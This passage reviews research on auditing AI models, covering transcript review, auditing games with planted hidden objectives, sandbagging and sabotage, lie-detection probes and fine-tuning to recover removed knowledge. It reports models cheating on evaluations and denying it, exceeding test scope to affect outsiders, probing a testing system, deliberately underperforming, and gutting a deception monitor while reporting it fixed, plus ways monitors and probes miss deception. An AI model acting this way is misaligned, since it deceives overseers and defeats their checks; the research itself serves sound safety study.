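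Realistic settings should make a test harder to recognise. Fable 5.2's behaviour on the ordinary programming task is consistent with this, but one task is weak evidence. Realism can also be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to leave internet access on in its hacking tests, including when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. This protects outsiders and makes answers harder to look up, but makes the test less like real use.

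### What transcripts add to a score

In the Mythos 5 tests, a score would have shown only whether the model found the flag. Someone had to examine the model's actions to learn that it had affected outsiders. Reading transcripts is the best-supported remedy for this problem, and it uncovered most of the cheating described above.

Nobody can read every transcript of a large test, so evaluators have AI models do most of the reading. Gabor and colleagues compared their AI judge with human reviewers and found it highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Subtler cases are harder to judge. When peralice first skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because the model's account of its work sounded honest. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the model's code differed from those in its account.

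AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar arrangement, in which an AI monitor reviews each run and staff read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes a capability result. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, and cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI treats these rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system, and set off a security alert. The run's score would have shown only an ordinary failure.

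Auditors can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they didn't reliably admit them, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI also found that the models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which used different models and tasks, found an explicit rationale in 72% of cases. Even at that rate, a monitor that read only the reasoning would find no explicit rationale in more than a quarter of cases, so it needs to see the model's actions too.

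Reading transcripts makes a fixed test more exploratory. The parties could keep the test fixed by agreeing in advance on an AI judge and a list of forbidden actions, but in practice evaluators change the search as they learn. CAISI and AISI both revised their monitors after checking what the early versions flagged. An audit agreement that releases only a score rules out this kind of review. Under such an agreement, Kouremetis could have reported the 41.5% pass rate but not the honest figure of 26.1%.

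Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how one finding can lead to another, and how a search can still be too narrow. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. While preparing transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed that the scan had missed a set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But Claude would not have reviewed a run in which a model misbehaved without leaving any sign of internet access, however serious the misbehavior.

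## Experiments in which auditors hunt for a planted failure

Anthropic can't be sure that its search of 481 million transcripts found every serious incident, because nobody has a complete list of incidents to compare the results with. Most real audits have the same problem. When an auditor finds nothing, her report would look the same whether the model is sound or she has missed something.

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a particular failure. A blue team then investigates the model without knowing what the failure is and writes a report, which the red team grades. Because the red team knows the right answer, it can count what the blue team missed. If it also hands over some models with no planted failure, it can count false alarms.

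Blue teams are mostly free to explore, so we learn more from these games about which tools and access help auditors explore than about whether exploring works better than a fixed list of questions. One experiment, AuditBench, comes close to comparing the two.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a failure that could plausibly arise on its own. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. A chatbot might learn to give answers that score highly instead of answers that please its users.

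To plant a failure for auditors to find, Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles about these flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, and even new flaws described only in a prompt. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers then trained it not to admit this aim.

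Four teams investigated the model over about three days, beginning with free exploration. The red team planned to follow this by showing them one odd habit, ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and asking what caused it. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed flaws in reward models and list more than 90% of those flaws.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data. Two of them could also use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable topic. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic and had only API access.

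| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Checked which features responded to a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviour | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Listed strange behaviours, then followed the features behind them | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Got the model to mention reward models, then planned to search the data for that term | 10 |
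| 4 | API only | Did not find the answer | 70 or more |

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the planted behaviours. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so team 4's failure is not evidence that outside auditors need them. Team 3 questioned the model much as an outsider would, and its advantage over team 4 was the training data. About 450 of the 4.5 million documents in one of the data files discussed the invented flaws, and each of the winning teams found some of them. No team had the weights without the data, so the game didn't test whether looking inside the model would have been enough.

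The fourth team also differed in its makeup and had one day less for the second part, although the successful teams finished so early that the extra day probably didn't matter. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among four teams had a one-in-four chance of falling on the API team.

The training data probably helped more in this game than it would in a real audit, because real training data seldom includes articles that explain why the model misbehaves. Team 3 also had some luck, because the AI-written documents kept reusing the same invented names. The team was about to search the data for "reward model", but first it searched for a name it had noticed elsewhere and found one of the planted articles.

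In principle, team 4 could have won too. The articles credited the list of flaws to a fictional Oxford study, and the model would describe the study and all 52 flaws to anyone who asked about the study directly, but team 4 didn't know to ask. The team noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but Marks and colleagues think the team had too many possible explanations to consider. For example, it couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each odd habit into the model separately. Looking at the training data would have ruled that out for many of the habits.

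*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller set of games, which also suggests that auditors who explore freely need a first clue. The auditors examined pairs of similar models, in one of which a red team had hidden a failure. With language models, they generally needed a hint about the failure before their methods worked. In one round, the red team had tried to erase a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, and standard benchmarks didn't help the auditors. After a strong hint, they compared how well the two models predicted various phrases and identified the altered one. In another round, the red team had hidden instructions in the model's prompt, and the auditors needed no hint because they could trick the model into repeating the instructions.

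### AuditBench and the prepared scenarios

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which can start each audit with no memory of the last. They trained 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems, and a third slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

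The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) with two ways of training the model to hide it. The stronger hiding method, KTO, penalises the model for confessing. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, the document-trained models confessed on about half of the test prompts before any training to hide the behaviour, and on about 2% after KTO.

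The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation and change that model's instructions, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses. The audit succeeded if another AI model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

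| The agent's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The last three tools get the model to write something other than its usual reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text. "Scaffolded" means a second AI model writes many varied prompts for the tool, runs them all and returns the results. Without scaffolding, the three tools did no better than chat.

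Petri is an automated auditing program that takes a list of "seed instructions", each describing a scenario to try, and develops each into a conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on every model with the same 106 default seeds and gave the agent the 50 transcripts that Petri had scored as most concerning or bizarre. The questions were only partly fixed in advance, because Petri could adapt within each conversation and the agent could still ask questions of its own.

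The seeds changed which failures the agent found much more than how many. The agent identified one planted behaviour, deferring to users even when they are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits with the Petri transcripts and in 17 of 64 with chat alone. Another planted behaviour was a strong concern for animals, which led the model to withhold information from users who might harm them. The transcripts reduced the agent's successes on this behaviour from 60 of 64 to 37.

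Petri's long conversations probably helped with deference, which a single question only sometimes reveals. But most of the seeds describe opportunities for serious sabotage, which have little to do with animals. They also diverted the agent from exploring on its own. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never considered.

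The overall gap of 4.6 points is small, and with only 14 behaviours, a different selection could have reversed it. The default seeds weren't designed for these behaviours, and a list that included a scenario about animals would surely have done better on the behaviour involving animals. But an auditor can't write a scenario for a failure she hasn't thought of, so for unnamed failures she would realistically have a badly matched list. Since the two approaches did well on different behaviours, she could also explore freely in some audits and start from the list in others.

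### Why better tools often didn't help

AuditBench also tested five tools for looking inside the model. They helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the weaker training, and lowered the success rate by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

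One likely reason is that a document-trained model has read descriptions of its own behaviour, so its activations contain the relevant topics. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and government. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to the activations.

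Scaffolded user sampling helped with the models that flatter Anthropic's researchers, but no white-box tool did. The sampling helped because the models wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then asked questions as staff of different AI companies and compared the answers. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another. The conversation-trained models with the stronger training were the hardest group, and no tool raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points.

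Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's audits. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Steering a model towards honesty, by adjusting its activations, often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but misread it. For example, one model was trained to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

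A real auditor could have the same trouble, so a list of the access a developer granted is weak evidence of what the auditor could find. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better, which makes the percentages more useful for comparing tools than for measuring what AI auditors can do now.

They also leave out false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and an audit could count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A developer who received those guesses would still have to work out which one was right.

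### Sandbagging and false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) took false alarms into account. In this game, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team supplied five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did worse than they could on some tests, and the other three were harmless. A hidden cue in the prompt restored the sandbaggers' full ability, which let the red team prove that they were underperforming. The red team trained the sandbaggers to make the kinds of mistakes that a weaker model makes. It also gave three of the five models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

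In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
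| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. An auditor who called every model harmless would have got three right. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model its developer should release. The team's probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model, but that doesn't explain the wrong classifications.

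Most of the false alarms came from exploration without a clear standard for what counted as suspicious. Besides using more common methods, the team tried 16 prompts on each model, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected jumps in its scores. Harmless models also responded to some of these prompts, and the prompts differed from model to model. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of making a harmless model look suspicious, at least one would do so 56% of the time. An auditor can guard against this by exploring first, then choosing one prompt and a threshold and repeating the test on new questions.

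Expectations also misled the blue team. The red team had padded Yew, a copy of a small, harmless model, to make it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

The team trained probes to tell honest statements from deceptive ones. The probes were more accurate than the team's prompts, but the team didn't trust them. They gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak. The team noticed this but couldn't correct for it. On Oak, the probes failed the team's own checks, so the team rightly ignored them.

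Fine-tuning gave the clearest evidence. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test raised its score on that test to at least its true level. But the same kind of training also raised Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by ten points, and the team continued to suspect Baobab even though it was harmless. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no change in Oak's hacking score, and wrongly became less suspicious of the model. Later analysis showed that training Oak on one example of a hacking task would have raised that score by about 35 points.

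Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, not why it first scored badly, can train it on one correct answer and test it again. The parties could write that step into a fixed-question audit in advance. It would be harder to apply to open-ended tasks such as research, where there may be nobody who can supply a correct answer. It might also fail on a model that works out for itself when to underperform, since these two models had only learned a habit.

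The result also depends on how hard the red team tried. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate how often such methods succeed, because they had only ten models and one blue team in all.

### Three saboteurs that didn't hide

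Anthropic used a game to test the audit it runs on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in evading audits. When an engineer asked one of them to fix a crashing program that monitors AI models for deception, it emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was working again.

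The audit began with Petri, which used about 700 seed instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly. For each saboteur, he put the chance that it was trying to harm the company above 97%. Someone tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

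Petri's overall report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. If an audit agreement had allowed the release of only the averages, two saboteurs would have looked no worse than the harmless models.

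This weakness came partly from the set-up. The harmless models in the game behaved worse than the ones Anthropic releases, and Treutlein and colleagues note that comparing the saboteurs' averages with a released model's would have exposed all three. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than intended, because they sometimes sabotaged programming work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Still, the audit found clear sabotage in models that committed it less than 1% of the time on ordinary customers' programming tasks.

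All three saboteurs sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. If a model only made its work slightly worse, no single transcript would show the sabotage. The auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with what it could do, which the blue team failed to do in the sandbagging game. A saboteur that recognised the audit as a test might also behave well until it was over.

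### Planted failures and natural ones

AuditBench's 58% doesn't mean that an audit would find 58% of the failures in a real model. Researchers chose the 14 behaviours, and nobody knows how closely those behaviours resemble failures that arise on their own. The auditors in these games also know that they may be looking for something planted. A red team has to name a failure before planting it, so even if the auditors aren't told what it is, the game can't include a failure that nobody has thought of.

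A planted failure may be unrealistically easy to detect from a model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of 33 specially trained models with those of the originals on random web text unrelated to the training. The differences often revealed the subject of the training. For example, in a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words about cookery. An AI investigator with this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat, and specific details more than 30 times as well. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. Half of the conversations that AuditBench used to plant behaviours were ordinary chats, which may be another reason why white-box tools helped less with the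 conversation-trained models.

The training can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took the decision rules planted in 80 published models and planted them again by a gentler method. The published models scored about 14% below the original model on a test of conversation, and the gentler method recovered much of the loss. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, improved most at recovering the rule in the models that recovered most in knowledge and conversation. A ranking of auditing tools can therefore depend on how the red team trained its models. Wang and colleagues list five checks that a red team should make, and found that both Marks and colleagues and AuditBench had reported only one, how often the model shows the planted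 behaviour. The current version of AuditBench also reports some checks for damage.

Results can change even when the planted failure stays the same. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the reward-model objective in a Llama model. A technique that got the original model to talk about itself in the third person had revealed information about the supposed flaws in 11.4% of attempts, but it revealed almost nothing on the new model. A sparse autoencoder found a feature that activated when the model exploited a flaw, but nobody ran a game to test whether a blue team would notice it.

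The way these models hide their failures is artificial too. They have been trained to deny a behaviour when asked about it, but a more capable model might detect an audit and adjust its behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, report that no planted model yet evades audits reliably in this way. They also found that some of AuditBench's concealment is shallow. They trained ordinary Llama models to imitate the answers that 14 of its models gave to everyday requests. When questioned directly, the originals confessed to their planted behaviour 22% of the time on average, while the imitators' rate peaked at 65%. The imitators had apparently learned the behaviour more readily than the concealment. The increase was much smaller when the original had the stronger training against confessing.

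An auditing game is more informative when the auditors lose. If a method misses a planted failure under good conditions, there is little reason to trust it to find a similar natural one. A method that finds the planted failure still has to be tested on natural ones.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a suspected behaviour by training a model on examples of it while letting only a small share of the model's weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built on, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. The researchers had chosen seven models that showed their behaviour clearly.

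They then tried two behaviours that had arisen on their own. Google's Gemma 3 expresses distress after several rounds of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, Qwen3.6 learned to make such claims at 64% of the level it reached with all of them free. It didn't learn to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs at all, and an earlier large search had not found either behaviour in it. Gemma 3 likewise learned to express distress more easily than to answer English questions in Greek.

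This method could help with triggered failures because the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. However, she needs to know which behaviour to look for to write the examples, and other researchers had already reported both of the natural behaviours. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

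## Experiments that vary the auditor's access, data and compute

Auditing games measure the value of access only roughly, because the teams often differ in more than access. Researchers can measure it more accurately by keeping the auditor the same and changing one resource at a time.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for audits, though the known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on it. They gave several reasons. An auditor can't try every input, so her guesses about which ones matter shape her conclusions. A developer that knows her tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, she can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. The model's explanations of its answers also often don't match how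 it reached them.

Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on an openly available model, then tried them on the closed models. Other researchers almost completely undid the safety training of models by fine-tuning the models on a few harmful examples. People who examined public training data found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

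Most of these studies compare tools rather than auditors. They show that some methods that need deep access work well, but not how much an auditor gains from each extra level of access, or whether more queries would have helped as much. The attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 are ambiguous evidence for the value of deep access, because an auditor with only API access to those models can also build an attack on an open model and try it on them. Casper and colleagues call deep access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

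### A trained probe in place of the auditor

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure what an auditor gains from access to the model, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power. They use a probe in place of the auditor. The probe is a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see and gives one answer, such as whether a reply is a lie. They train it on cases with known answers, then test it on new ones.

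They repeat this for every combination of resources on a grid. The lowest level of access covers only the model's outputs. Higher levels add the scores or probabilities behind those outputs, then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They use the number of trainable weights in the probe as a proxy for computing power.

Combinations that score equally well form a curve. If an auditor scores the same with 1,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers as she does with 100 transcripts and access to one layer, that access cuts the number of transcripts she needs by a factor of ten. If extra access leaves her score unchanged, she has no reason to negotiate for it.

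Each score is a lower bound, because a better probe might score higher with the same resources. The method is for researchers rather than working auditors, since it requires having every level of access and knowing the right answers in advance.

| Question | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's decisions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
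| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | More access |
| Is this reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | Access to one hidden layer |

### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

For the fairness question, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers that made yes-or-no decisions from five inputs, including group membership. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups equally and others for treating them differently, which produced a wide range of gaps between the groups' approval rates. A gap of 1 means the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

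With probes of at least 10,000 weights, increasing the number of queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The auditor can estimate the gap from outputs alone, because it is the difference between the two groups' average outputs. Her main problem is sampling error. If she simply compares two people from each group, the standard error can be as high as 50 percentage points, but with 50 people from each it is at most 10. A regulator who wants only the gap should ask for more queries before asking for the model's internals.

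Access mattered much more when the developer might have swapped the answers. For example, a lender's model might reject an applicant, and the lender might then report the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it approved. The probe takes the first applicant's details and the reported answer as input and checks whether they belong together. Goyal and colleagues score the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

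Probes given only the yes-or-no decision stayed at about 0.50, however much data they had. On average, adding the raw score behind the decision raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the first hidden layer by 0.05, and the middle layer by almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps the most information about which applicant the model actually processed. With all this access, the average reached only about 0.69, though that includes probes trained on very little data.

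The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer looked for a substitute applicant with an equally decisive score. In a variant, the developer used the most similar applicant with the opposite decision. These applicants were usually borderline cases with raw scores near zero, so a probe that could see the raw score detected the swaps almost perfectly.

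The 0.50 result applies to an auditor who judges each answer separately. She could also compare answers with one another, which is how Le Merrer and Trédan's auditor catches a lying bouncer. If she had a copy of the weights, she could run the query herself and wouldn't need to detect a swap.

### Lies in language models

For the third question, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. A user asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true, and the model also gets a hidden instruction to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model usually gets that statement right. The probe receives the user's question and the model's reply, but not the hidden instruction.

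The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer brought most of the benefit, and access to five more added little. Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for having no hidden layer. The average score was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and none. The 0.90 also required word probabilities, which many black-box auditors don't get. With text alone, the score was 0.86.

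The exchange rate varies a good deal from model to model:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

Without Qwen, the averages are 0.910 and 0.905, and the advantage of the hidden layer disappears. On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts without a hidden layer worked as well as 100 transcripts with one. A rule that set the level of access from tests on Qwen would therefore be wrong for Mistral.

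Computing power hardly mattered. A probe 25 times larger scored at most 0.035 higher, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probes. Preparing the data takes work that is easy to overlook, however, because somebody has to establish which of the 3,000 replies are lies before training the probe on them.

### When the kind of lie changes

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie. In the first, the user mentions a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it can answer. In the second, the model picks a different option from the one it normally chooses. In the third, it describes its own character as the opposite of what it usually claims.

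With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. A dash means the collection has no suitable transcripts for that model.

| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing a dangerous answer | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Same test, using only replies that deny knowledge | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
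| Picks a different option under pressure | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Misdescribes its own character | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

The probe's score on Qwen falls from 0.87 to 0.62 when every reply is a denial. The probe had apparently relied partly on the difference between "I don't know" and "yes", which doesn't help when an honest denial and a lie use the same words.

More training data sometimes made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lie. With full access, their average score on these lies was 0.70 after training on 100 transcripts and 0.67 after 3,000. More data lowered the score in seven of the 11 combinations of model and test and raised it in the other four. More access could also lower scores. When Llama picked a different option under pressure, probes scored 0.57 with text and word probabilities but 0.49 with all the hidden layers.

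A likely reason is that a probe with more detail can fit its training examples too closely. The hidden layers may carry traces of the instruction to deceive, so the probe could learn to recognise that instruction instead of the lie. This fits the results for Llama, which had its best score on a new kind of lie in the character test, where some prompts also tell the model to lie.

Suppose an audit agreement gives the auditor access to every hidden layer but fixes this one probe and a pass mark. She would catch nearly all of Llama's lies about cities, and her validation results would look excellent. But she would do no better than chance when Llama chose a different answer under pressure, and her access to the hidden layers wouldn't help because the agreement let her use it for only one question.

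An exploratory auditor might notice the problem, collect some of the new lies and train another probe. We can't tell from this study how much that would help, because no probe in it chose its own queries. Goyal and colleagues mention adaptive questioning only as a resource that others could add to the grid.

### Can a broader detector close the gap?

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an overall AUROC of 0.94 on a small Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one. But more than 90% of the lies in the test were ones the model had been instructed to tell. On spontaneous lies, the detector scored between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and how the detector was trained. Spontaneous lies matter more to an auditor, but the test included too few of them to lower the overall score much.

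In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examine a probe that scored 0.12 on Llama's denials of knowledge, usually rating an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie. Checking only whether the reply denied knowledge would have scored 0.92, since nearly all the lies in that test were denials. To remove the effect of wording, they put the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. The detector they built from the difference between the two cases distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and, narrowly, on a third, but not on the fourth.

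Six detectors were also tested with false alarms limited to 1% of honest replies, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If one reply in 100 were a lie, a detector with a 47% catch rate would flag 47 lies and 99 honest replies out of every 10,000 replies.

Building a separate probe for each kind of deception is only a partial solution. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe made for a given kind ranked among the top three for that kind in 8 of 16 cases. Some kinds were easy for many probes to detect, which suggests they had partly learned a general sign of deceptive intent.

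*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a broad detector can work. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, including deception games, false answers to follow-up questions and misreported results from software tools. They then tested a probe on two models that denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so a reader couldn't identify the lie from the text alone. The probe scored 0.995, and at one threshold it caught 94% of the lies with false alarms on 3% of the honest replies.

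Poor transfer is therefore not inevitable. Extra data helped more in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study, possibly because they drew on many kinds of lie, while Goyal and colleagues added more examples of a single kind. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also used different models and more elaborate probes, which may explain part of the difference. The probes are meant to detect only statements that the model believes are false, so they don't cover a model that misleads people with carefully chosen truths.

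### What further training reveals

Fine-tuning access lets an auditor check whether a model has really lost an ability it seems to lack. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology.

They applied eight methods for removing knowledge to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and saved eight versions from each method. A model from earlier research made 65 in total. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's weights or activations. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%.

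| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Removal method with the best overall score | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Removal method most resistant to tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who could only write prompts would have concluded that the best method had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering showed that most of it was still there. The extra training probably recovered old knowledge rather than teaching the model the answers, because the best tampering attack raised the original model's score by only one point. The method that resisted tampering left the model barely able to write fluently, so the model's developer would have little use for it.

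The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that most of the research team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Che and colleagues say that 16 training steps were enough to restore the knowledge, although their appendix lists some runs of 25 or 50. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

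Prompt attacks give only a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, because a better prompt may exist. Fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate. Che and colleagues compare it to designing a building for several times its expected load. Tampering is also a realistic threat if anyone can download the weights or a thief steals them. If customers can use a model only through an API that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the 66% may overstate what they could get out of it.

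The experiments used one family of small models. Success at recovering answers on the first biology test only weakly predicted scores on another, from the UK AI Security Institute. An auditor who tampers with a model still has to choose which ability to look for.

Earlier work suggests that the auditor may not have to choose very precisely what to train on. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore a hidden ability in full, much as one correct answer restored a sandbagging model's score in later work. Training on one ability could also restore others, even those locked with a different password. The lie probes, by contrast, became more specialised with more training. But the researchers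 had hidden all these abilities in a similar way, and training on one ability might not restore the others in a model that hid them by some other means.

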